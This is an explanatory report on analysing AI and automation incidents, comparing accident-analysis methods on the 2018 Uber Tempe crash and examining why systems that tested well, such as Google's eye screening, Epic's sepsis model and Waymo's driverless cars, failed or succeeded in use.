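A fault tree is a diagram with the harm at the top and the events that could produce it underneath. An AND gate joins events that must all happen for the harm to occur, and an OR gate joins events that are each enough to cause it alone. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, traces the method to Bell Laboratories in 1962 and compares eight methods by applying each to the Tempe crash.

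Take the warehouse robot arm again, and suppose that it injures a worker only if its camera misses the person and a supervisor also fails to cut the power. An AND gate joins the two failures, and the probability of an injury each time someone comes within reach is:

P(injury) = P(camera misses) × P(supervisor fails, given that the camera misses)

If the camera misses one person in 100 and the supervisor fails to act one time in five, whether or not the camera misses someone, the probability of an injury is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one injury in 500 approaches.

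But the camera works less well in dim light, and the warehouse may be dimmest late in the evening, when the supervisor is tired. If the supervisor fails to act in 60% of the cases that the camera misses, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. The supervisor's average failure rate may still be 20%, because the camera's misses are a tiny part of the shift. A company that tested the camera and the supervisor separately would correctly measure 0.01 and 0.2, but multiplying them would give 0.002, a third of the actual risk.

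One safeguard can also weaken another. The NTSB cites research showing that people are less likely to notice a failure in an automated system that rarely fails, an effect known as automation complacency. If engineers halved the camera's miss rate to 0.005 and this doubled the supervisor's failure rate to 0.4, the injury rate would still be 0.002.

For Tempe, an AND gate would join the woman's crossing, the software's failure to avoid her and the operator's failure to take over. Nobody has reliable probabilities for these events, but the tree is still useful because it shows which failures had to coincide and helps analysts check whether they were independent. They probably were not, because the software gave no warning when it suspended braking, so an operator who had looked away had no alert telling her to take over.

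Stanton and colleagues object that tree methods break an accident into parts and so tend to lead investigators towards faulty components and human error. An engineer can add a box for "weak safety management", but it is hard to decide which gate it belongs under or to estimate its probability.

### Layered defences

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes people make at the time. Others are weaknesses that managers or designers created long before, which do no harm until something else goes wrong.

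Uber's testing programme had at least five defences against hitting a pedestrian, and all of them had holes:

- The driving software could brake, but only within the limits described above.
- Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.
- A second operator used to ride in each car. Uber removed this person in autumn 2017, after a new tablet made it easier to log events, which allowed the company to run more cars.
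- The remaining operator was looking at her phone.
- Supervisors could review video from inside the cars, but rarely did.

Seen this way, the crash came from a series of decisions that each had a reason but reduced the same safety margin. An engineer could defend switching off Volvo's braking because an operator was watching, and a manager could defend using only one operator because the software was improving. The NTSB reasons this way in much of its analysis and repeatedly refers in its findings to lost layers of "safety redundancy".

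The Swiss cheese model is easy to grasp, but it does little to help an investigator find the holes. It also makes the slices look independent. In Tempe they depended on each other, since Uber had designed the software's emergency response around the operator.

### The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned Reason's idea into a checklist for aviation accidents, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which they published in 2001. It has four levels, and an investigator looks for failures at each, starting with the person closest to the accident. The facts of the Tempe crash could fill it in as follows:

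| HFACS level | Tempe |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The operator watched her phone, which company rules prohibited |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Automation complacency after 73 trips on the route; nobody else in the car |
| Unsafe supervision | Supervisors rarely checked the video and had no record of reviewing hers |
| Organisational influences | Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan |

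Because HFACS uses fixed categories, a company can compare incidents. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. These responses treated each case as an unsafe act. Coding all 18 cases with HFACS would have recorded the same supervision problem for most of them, which might have persuaded a manager that discipline wasn't enough.

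HFACS suits AI less well in other respects. The software's changing labels would have to be classed as preconditions, as part of the operator's technological environment, even though the software was driving. The highest level in the original scheme is the organisation, so there is no category for Arizona's decision to let Uber test without submitting a safety plan.

### CAST

*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists HFACS among four "systems thinking" methods that researchers have used widely since 2000. Another is Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed from her view of safety as a problem of control. Regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations and operators constrain machines. Each sends instructions down and needs feedback from the level below. In Leveson's account, accidents happen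 when a necessary constraint is missing or unenforced, or when feedback is absent, late or wrong.

An investigator using CAST draws this structure and examines each part of it. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four things to record: the part's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the context, and any flaws in its mental model, meaning its picture of the situation. The aim is to find out why people behaved as they did rather than who was to blame. In shortened form, the results for Tempe might look like this:

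| Part | Responsibility | Control that was missing | Context and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Avoid collisions | Prompt, full braking | Its designers feared false alarms and relied on the operator |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over | Attention | Many uneventful trips; no alert when braking was suspended |
| Uber's managers | Keep testing safe | A second operator; regular video checks | They believed that the tablet had made the job manageable for one person |
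| Arizona | Protect road users | An application process with a safety review | No federal standard to apply |
| NHTSA | Set safety standards | Compulsory safety reports from companies | It wanted to avoid holding back innovation |

The table shows more clearly than the other methods that, at each level, the people who could have stepped in lacked information that already existed one level below. The software suspended braking but did not alert the operator. Cameras recorded operators using their phones, but supervisors seldom looked at the footage. Uber knew how its tests worked, but Arizona never required the company to explain them.

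*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that investigators have applied CAST to the Fukushima nuclear disaster, the Boeing 737 Max and the 2008 financial crisis. The paper recommends a related method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for finding hazards before an AI system fails. Both methods use the same diagram of controls, so a company that has already drawn one for STPA could start a CAST investigation quickly.

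CAST is slow without that preparation, and it requires access to managers and internal documents that outside researchers seldom have. Few companies could use it for every incident. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) recommends that operators set clear priorities for which incidents and near misses to investigate.

### Which cause comes first

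None of the four methods produces an official ranking, apart from a fault tree with reliable probabilities. But each draws attention to some causes before others:

| Method | Causes it puts first in Tempe | Causes it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | The operator's inattention and the software's failure to brake | Safety management |
| Layered defences | The loss of the second operator and of Volvo's braking | Links between the defences |
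| HFACS | The operator's phone use, then poor supervision | The software's design; regulators |
| CAST | Uber's safety management and the missing feedback | How much each factor changed the odds |

The NTSB's own ordering of the causes is closest to that of HFACS. The agency gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It then listed contributing factors, beginning with Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". The other factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

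Marc Green, a human-factors expert, finds this order inexplicable. He argues that the NTSB correctly emphasised that a person will inevitably lose vigilance after dozens of routine trips, but then named the operator as the probable cause. He also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it attributes the fault to the operator's state of mind instead of her circumstances.

The operator broke a rule she knew. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break, which is hard to call a mere lapse of attention. Still, Green is right about prevention. The NTSB concludes that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, so another operator in the same job might well have stopped paying attention too. The NTSB addressed two of its six recommendations to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to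 an association of state motor vehicle agencies and one to Uber. In three of them it asked for plans or safeguards to deal with inattentive operators, which treats inattention as a risk for companies and regulators to manage.

Stanton and colleagues recommended a different method for road crashes, AcciMap. Investigators place contributing factors at six levels, from equipment up to government, and draw lines between those that influenced each other. Of the methods compared, only AcciMap and CAST covered all six levels, and AcciMap did best overall. The comparison somewhat favoured AcciMap because its creator, Jens Rasmussen, also devised the principles of accident causation behind two of the four sets of criteria. The researchers acknowledge this connection for one of the two sets. They also rated the methods' practicality themselves. Their study is better evidence that the methods differ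 in what they cover than that AcciMap is the best.

### Where to stop

Many companies end a review by naming a "root cause", which critics say is just the point where the investigator stopped asking why. In Tempe, the car hit the woman because the operator wasn't watching the road. The operator could keep looking away because she was alone and supervisors rarely checked on her. They rarely checked because nobody at Uber's self-driving unit had safety as a full-time job, and the unit could test that way on public roads because Arizona did not require a safety plan. An investigator could call any of these the root cause, and the choice often decides who gets the blame.

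In slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, Leveson argues that chains of events leave out the wider conditions that make accidents likely. Some people with lung cancer have never smoked, she notes, so strict chain-of-events reasoning would imply that smoking does not cause it. The same reasoning would imply that Uber's management was not at fault, since many companies with weak safety management have not killed anyone.

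A review can be useful without naming a single root cause. Defenders of root cause analysis can fairly say that an investigation has to end somewhere, and that a list of everything from a phone to federal policy doesn't help an engineer decide what to do next. A review can meet both concerns by listing several contributing factors, giving the evidence for each, and stopping at conditions that somebody has the power to change. The NTSB's recommendations more or less do this, even though its statement of probable cause names one person's failure.

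The label can still matter outside the review. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*). Neither outcome produced a judgment on Uber's safety management.

### Hindsight

Investigators know the outcome, so warning signs look clearer to them than they did to the people involved. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the Uber crash was "predictable and avoidable". But a manager at Uber in February 2018 could have pointed to evidence against that view. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Since September 2016 they had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. Records for that stretch of road showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years.

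Investigators can limit hindsight bias by judging decisions only on what people knew, or could easily have found out, before the event. The case against Uber holds up fairly well by this standard. The company knew that pedestrians crossed where its software did not expect them, because its operators had met jaywalkers during tests and its training course included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. It also knew that operators did not always watch the road, because it had already caught 18 of them using their phones. It would have been harder to foresee that the software would keep reclassifying one woman for four seconds, so investigators should be slower to blame anyone for that.

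In CAST, the investigator has to record what made each decision seem reasonable at the time. If the only explanation is that someone was careless, the analysis is probably unfinished.

### When no part is broken

Older methods of causal analysis suit machines whose failures can be traced to a faulty part, such as a sheared bolt or a stuck valve. A neural network may give a wrong answer while every component works as designed, and its engineers may be unable to say which of its millions of parameters was responsible. On this view, causal analysis can only conclude that the model got it wrong.

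The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash identified a design choice that made the classifier's errors dangerous. Each time the classifier changed the woman's label, the system erased the record of her path. Uber later removed this rule. The NTSB did not explain why the label switched from "vehicle" to "other" and back, and did not need to, because classifiers make mistakes and their designers should expect them.

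Investigators can look for the point where a predictable error went uncorrected, without needing to find a fault inside the neural network. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel devised the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which is based on the idea that normal variation in several activities can combine to cause an accident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI. Its example is a plausible but wrong output that passes through review, publication and decision steps, each of which works as intended.

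This reply is weaker when one large network does nearly everything. Uber's software had separate stages for detecting objects, predicting their paths and braking, so investigators could see where the information was lost. With a chatbot, they may have only the prompt and the answer. They can change the prompt a little at a time and run each version repeatedly, which shows what makes the failure more likely but not how the model produced it. Similar experiments can test the causes in Sidhu and colleagues' framework for AI agents, which covers training, context and errors in reasoning. Knowing what makes a failure more likely is often enough to choose a remedy.

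### From cause to remedy

The last task is to match each contributing factor with a change. Popchanovska and colleagues provide a vocabulary for this, a taxonomy of responses to AI incidents with eight categories and 32 subcategories. Four of the categories come from an MIT taxonomy of measures that published frameworks recommend, and the researchers added the other four after studying news reports of what happened following real incidents. Applied to Tempe, the categories look like this:

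| Problem | Response | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger from further tests | Uber stopped road testing the next day; Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later | Corrective and restrictive actions; legal, regulatory and enforcement actions |
| Lost tracking history and limited braking | Uber kept each object's history, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking on | Technical and security controls |
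| A lone, unsupervised operator | Uber put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away | Operational process controls |
| Weak safety management | Uber created a separate safety department | Governance and oversight controls |
| The family's loss | Uber settled out of court | Financial, economic and market controls |
| A brick pattern on the median that looked like a path | The city replaced it with rocks and added signs | No obvious category |

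One of the remaining two categories is transparency and accountability controls, such as the safety report that Uber published in November 2018. The other is avoidance and denial. The city replaced the brick pattern even though the NTSB did not list it as a factor and could not establish how the woman had reached the median. The replacement was cheap and may prevent another death, so it made sense not to wait for proof that the pattern had contributed.

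The responses also differ in how much they rely on people. The software changes and Volvo's braking can protect a pedestrian even if the operator looks away. A second operator and a chime are useful but still depend on people watching a machine that seldom fails. Only road tests can show whether such fixes work.

To see which responses are common, Popchanovska and colleagues collected one news article for each of 9,705 entries in the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They used a language model to extract the actions that people or organisations took after each incident, and it found such actions in 6,902 articles (71%). The categories the researchers had added to the MIT taxonomy accounted for 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the source. Much of what follows an AI incident, such as lawsuits, fines, compensation and withdrawn features, therefore falls outside the planned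 safety measures that most frameworks describe.

Denial made up only 288 of roughly 24,000 labels, or about 1%. This probably understates how defensive companies are, because the definition of denial excludes defences in court and cases where companies dispute technical claims but still fix the problem. The researchers argue, in Leveson's terms, that denial delays the feedback regulators and courts need to act.

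The figures cover only the actions by organisations that the press reported. Lawsuits are public, but a company may not disclose that it has retrained a model. The same incident can also be counted more than once if it appears in several databases. A second language model checked 375 of the extracted statements against the original articles and rated 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the others had dropped the article's hedging or attribution, so a company's claim to have fixed a problem can be recorded as fact. Even accurate records would not show whether a response worked, which Popchanovska and colleagues leave to later research.

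## Why systems that test well fail in use

Companies usually test an AI system before releasing it, so incident reviewers often have to explain why a system that passed its tests then failed. A test measures how often a system fails on one set of inputs, under one set of conditions and by one definition of failure, and all three can be different in use.

### Six explanations

The simplest explanation is that the inputs in use differ from those in the test. A neural network that learned from sharp photographs relies on details that blur destroys, so it makes more mistakes on blurred ones. Researchers call this change in inputs distribution shift. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) reports on a commercial system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Its developers built it using photographs that hospital experts took through dilated pupils. In India, field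 workers with little training photographed 11,199 people house to house, using a handheld camera and without dilating their pupils. The system flagged 63% of the eyes that needed a referral, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged needed one. A face-matching benchmark made up of clear portraits has a similar weakness if the police search with frames from a security camera.

Some conditions are so rare that the test set doesn't include them. If one input in 10,000 shows a person in a bulky costume, a random test set of 3,000 inputs has a 74% chance of containing none. A system that handles a million inputs a day will receive about 100 of them.

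The test may also measure something other than what users need. If 3% of patients have a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is 97% accurate but finds none of the patients who have it. Other mismatches are harder to spot. For example, a test may count an alarm as correct even if it sounds after the doctor has started treatment.

Components can pass their own tests and still fail together. If five components in a chain are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only about 90% of the time. A chain can also fail when every component works as specified, for example if one outputs a distance in metres and the next reads it as feet.

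People may use a system or its output in ways the testers did not foresee. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab, but gave worse results than a Google search when volunteers phrased the questions themselves.

A software change can also break something that used to work. Suppose the old version of a system fails 50 of 1,000 test cases and the new version fails 40. The new version is better on average, but 25 of its 40 failures could be cases that the old version handled correctly, and users who had learned to trust the system on those cases would have no warning. A software change contributed to Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had passed its tests.

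### Separating the explanations

Several of these explanations can apply to the same failure, and reviewers can sometimes measure how much each contributed. Take a system that classifies photographs with 99% accuracy when they are clear and 80% when they are poor. The developer's test set has 5% poor photographs, so the test gives:

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% = 98.05%

In the clinics that buy the system, 60% of the photographs are poor. If nothing else has changed, its accuracy there should be:

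0.40 × 99% + 0.60 × 80% = 87.6%

The different mix of photographs therefore explains a fall of about 10.5 points. But if the clinics find that the system is right only 82% of the time, this simple kind of distribution shift doesn't explain the other 5.6 points of the fall.

Reviewers should first rule out chance as the explanation for the difference between 87.6% and 82%. If the clinics checked only 100 photographs, the 95% interval around 82% runs from about 74% to 90%, so the difference may be due to chance. With 400 photographs, the interval runs from about 78% to 86%, which excludes 87.6%.

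Three checks can then narrow down the cause:

1. Replay the logs. Engineers run the saved photographs through the same software version that the clinics used. If accuracy rises to 87.6%, the model is probably not at fault, and something around it is. Perhaps a slow connection cut off some of the files, or staff entered results under the wrong patient. If accuracy is still 82%, the model does make these mistakes on these photographs.
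2. Compare versions. Engineers run the same photographs through the version that passed the original test. If this version scores 87.6%, a later update cost the 5.6 points. If it also scores 82%, the update is not the cause.
3. Match samples. Reviewers pair photographs from the clinics with photographs from the test set that are alike in known respects, such as sharpness, brightness and the patient's age. They then compare the system's accuracy on the two sets.

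Suppose that the replay and the old version both give 82%. The system is still 99% accurate on the clinics' clear photographs, so it must be about 71% accurate on their poor ones. All the poor photographs in the test set were blurred, and matching shows that the system is right on 80% of the clinics' blurred photographs, the same as in the test. But half of the clinics' poor photographs are dark instead, and the system is right on only 61% of those. The missing points come from these dark photographs, which the test set did not contain.

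These checks require a log of the exact file the model received and the right answer for each photograph, which is hardest to establish when the photograph is poor. Replaying logged inputs also works less well when people respond to the system. In a conversation with a chatbot, what the user types next depends on the chatbot's last answer, so engineers who replay an old conversation through a new version can test only one reply at a time.

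### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-screening system is a well-documented case of a model that tested well but had problems in use. It detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, and that nurses who sent photographs to a specialist could wait ten weeks for an answer. The system could in principle give one in ten minutes.

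Researchers first tested the diabetic retinopathy system on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), it detected 97% of the cases that called for a referral, compared with 74% for human graders, but raised slightly more false alarms. The photographs came from the right country and the right kind of patient, but all of them were clear enough to grade, so the test could not show how often the system would decline to give an answer.

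*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) then studied its use at 11 Thai clinics by observing and interviewing nurses. The system rejected any photograph below a set quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and it rejected more than a fifth of their images. The clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Some nurses wasted time retaking or editing photographs that they believed showed healthy eyes. The software also had to upload each image, which was slow in clinics with poor internet connections. One nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of the day.

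A rejected photograph doesn't count as an error in a test of accuracy on gradable images. But if a system rejects 21% of photographs and is right about 95% of the rest, only about 75% of patients get a correct answer.

Poor light caused many of the rejections, and the choice of test images had hidden the problem. Under the referral rule, each rejection then meant a trip for the patient. Google's team could change that rule without altering the model. Eye specialists began to review rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records, so the clinics no longer referred every such patient automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

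The model itself was accurate in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. The model detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked each image as a safeguard. The two had nearly identical false-alarm rates.

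Google's partners have since used the system on a much larger scale in India. After it had screened about 600,000 patients, Brant, Singh and colleagues checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites (*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, 2025). The system found 97.0% of severe cases. It graded the few it missed as moderate, so those patients were still referred. These results may slightly overstate the system's accuracy, because the researchers kept only photographs on which all three human graders reached a consensus, and some of the researchers work for Google.

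The system still rejected 20.9% of the photographs in India as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for human graders. For patients over 60, the system rejected 32.5%. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the grades. A lower threshold would send fewer people for unnecessary visits but would probably produce more wrong grades, so the accuracy and the rejection rate are hard to interpret separately. Google now licenses the model to partners in both countries.

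### The Epic sepsis model

In the Thai clinics, the model's results for the photographs it accepted were about as accurate as in its tests. With the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, even the predictions were less accurate than the developer had reported. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model used patients' records to calculate a new risk score every 15 minutes.

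*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

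The results were worse in practical terms. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and whom an alert might have helped.

Part of the gap came from how success was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. Hospitals assign those codes for payment, but a doctor needs a warning before the disease is obvious.

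The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order helps the model predict sepsis but makes the prediction less useful. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Including those scores in a test can make the model look better than it is at warning doctors of sepsis they don't already suspect.

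Differences between hospitals also affected the model's performance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside evaluations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other illnesses in very sick patients. These differences in performance are another example of distribution shift, although studies also define sepsis differently.

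Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust with their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The old version silently scored the same patients, so the researchers could compare the two directly.

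| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site. Epic changed the type of model and the training and also added local adjustment, so it is unclear from the comparison which change helped most. The comparison also slightly favours the new version, because doctors saw only its alerts, and an alert could prompt them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Sepsis rates changed little after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

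Many alerts are still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or get too many alerts.

A developer could honestly report considerably different results for the same system depending on what is counted. At Michigan, the threshold caught 60% of sepsis patients if one high score at any time before onset was enough. When the researchers looked at each score separately, only 25% of the scores followed by sepsis within four hours were high.

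In August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version of its sepsis model, while 95 used the second. The health reporter Anuja Vaidya quotes the company as agreeing that such models benefit from local validation, which means testing them on a hospital's own patients. That work falls to hospitals, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without doing it.

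### Breast screening in Sweden

In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system for breast screening worked as promised in use. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

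The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. This is a better test of screening than the number of cancers found, because a programme can raise that number by detecting cancers that would never have caused harm. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (roughly 82 cases) and 1.76 without it (roughly 93).

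The trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline reported a 12% cut. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers set out to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the result just met that standard. Other results were clearer. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the control group, with the same rate of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

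The MASAI trial avoided most of the problems of the Thai and Epic tests. It enrolled women who normally attend screening, radiologists used the software as they would in routine practice, and the main outcome was one that patients care about. But the results apply only to one way of using the software in one country. They do not cover, for example, a clinic that uses the software to dismiss low-scoring scans without a radiologist.

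### Failures between components

Medical systems like these mostly contain one model with a defined task, but many newer products combine several components. A company's support assistant, for example, may search a library of documents, pass the results to a language model and let the model use other software, such as a booking system.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents in such systems. They took 97 from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from anonymised company reports dating from January 2024 to December 2025. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components and have a documented root cause. It also had to have affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. The researchers sorted the incidents into five categories by where the failure began:

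| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | The search index no longer matches the documents or the search software |
| Generation | 31 | The language model invents an answer from irrelevant passages |
| Tools | 29 | One slow outside service holds up the whole system |
| Orchestration | 28 | The controlling program repeats a failed step without end |
| Integration | 24 | Two components encode the same text differently |

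In one company's system, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, which converts text into vectors, but nobody updated the component that converted users' questions. The system was then comparing vectors from two different models, so it often retrieved irrelevant documents. It still retrieved the usual number, and the language model still wrote fluent answers. Engineers did not investigate until a user complained nine days later. Testing each component separately would have missed the problem, because both embedding models worked.

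In 51% of the incidents the system kept producing wrong output while passing all its health checks. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. *Evaluation Blindness* found a similar proportion of silent failures, 19 of 36 public incidents (53%). But that study chose incidents with documented harm, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

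Failures that nobody noticed could not enter the sample, so the figures probably understate how common silent failures are and how long they last. The open-source incidents come largely from two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and the company reports come from a few organisations. Because each incident had to involve two interacting components, the study cannot show what share of all AI failures arises between components. The researchers did not record exposure, so they could not calculate a failure rate. The two coders reached a kappa of 0.84, but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences.

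Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components, introduced 23 kinds of fault and measured how well various safeguards worked. Checks on the quality of what one component passed to the next caught 73% of silent failures and added a median of about an eighth of a second to each request. Strict rules on data formats prevented 92% of integration failures. These results are promising for measures that need fairly few resources, but the researchers chose the faults and the safeguards together, and real failures will include some that neither they nor the companies have thought of.

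### Faulty tests or unforeseen use

People who blame the tests can point to the Epic model, whose weakness the Michigan researchers exposed using records the hospital already had. Any large hospital could have done the same before switching the model on. Google's Thai test could similarly have included ungradable photographs. On this view, developers choose convenient data and measures, and better testing would have revealed most of the problems that surprise people in the field.

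The opposing view is that even a perfect test of the model would leave out much of what goes wrong. Testing on photographs could not have shown that patients would struggle to take another day off work, or that a clinic's internet connection would almost stop screening. The chatbots in the Science News report could produce the right medical information, but the people using them did not get it. Users also change their behaviour once a system is in use, as doctors do when they start to ignore frequent alarms.

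The disagreement affects who pays for the remedy. If the tests are at fault, the developer should improve them. If the problem is how people use the system, the clinic may have to buy better lamps or retrain its nurses, so the developer has an interest in blaming the way the system is used. Nurses who screen dozens of patients an hour in a dim room are not misusing a screening tool, and a developer who sells to such clinics should expect dark photographs.

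The evidence here suggests that the tests were to blame for the Epic model's failure, and the conditions of use for much of the trouble in Thailand. But the two explanations overlap, because researchers can also test a system in use. Beede and colleagues did this by watching nurses work, and the MASAI researchers did it by randomising women within a working screening programme. Both teams learned things that testing the software alone could not have shown.

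Field trials are too slow to be the only safeguard. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, while a company may update a chatbot several times in a month. A hospital can reasonably demand a field trial before it adopts a new kind of system. For each later update, engineers will usually have to replay recent cases through the old and new versions instead, and monitor the new version for problems the replay missed.

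## Autonomous vehicles: from failure to recall

When a school bus in the United States stops for children, its red lights flash and an arm with a stop sign swings out from its side. Other drivers generally have to stop until the arm folds back. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past them while the arms were still out.

Waymo knows of no collisions from this defect, but the public record of the case is unusually full. The company explained the cause in a recall report, NHTSA published its questions to the company, and the NTSB is investigating. A recall is a manufacturer's formal declaration of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns its driverless cars and usually fixes defects with software updates, so the cars don't have to go to a garage.

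### The update and the older feature

Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature did not make cars pass stopped school buses until a software release of August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. The failure happened in four steps:

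1. A school bus stopped with its lights flashing or its stop arm out, and the car slowed or stopped for it.
2. Because of the new prediction method, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature put moving out of the way ahead of staying still.
4. The car drove on before the bus had finished.

The older feature makes sense when a city bus is trying to pull out, and the new prediction method may well have been better in most traffic. The failure came from combining the two, so engineers who tested only the new predictions could have missed it.

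| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known event |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
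| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

Waymo found the first known event through its own monitoring. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted, and nobody issued a ticket. NHTSA learned of the problem from the news. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta on the same day, 22 September, in which a car stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a bus and down its other side, near children who were getting off. It is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same event, because the car stops in one and slows to 5 mph in the other.

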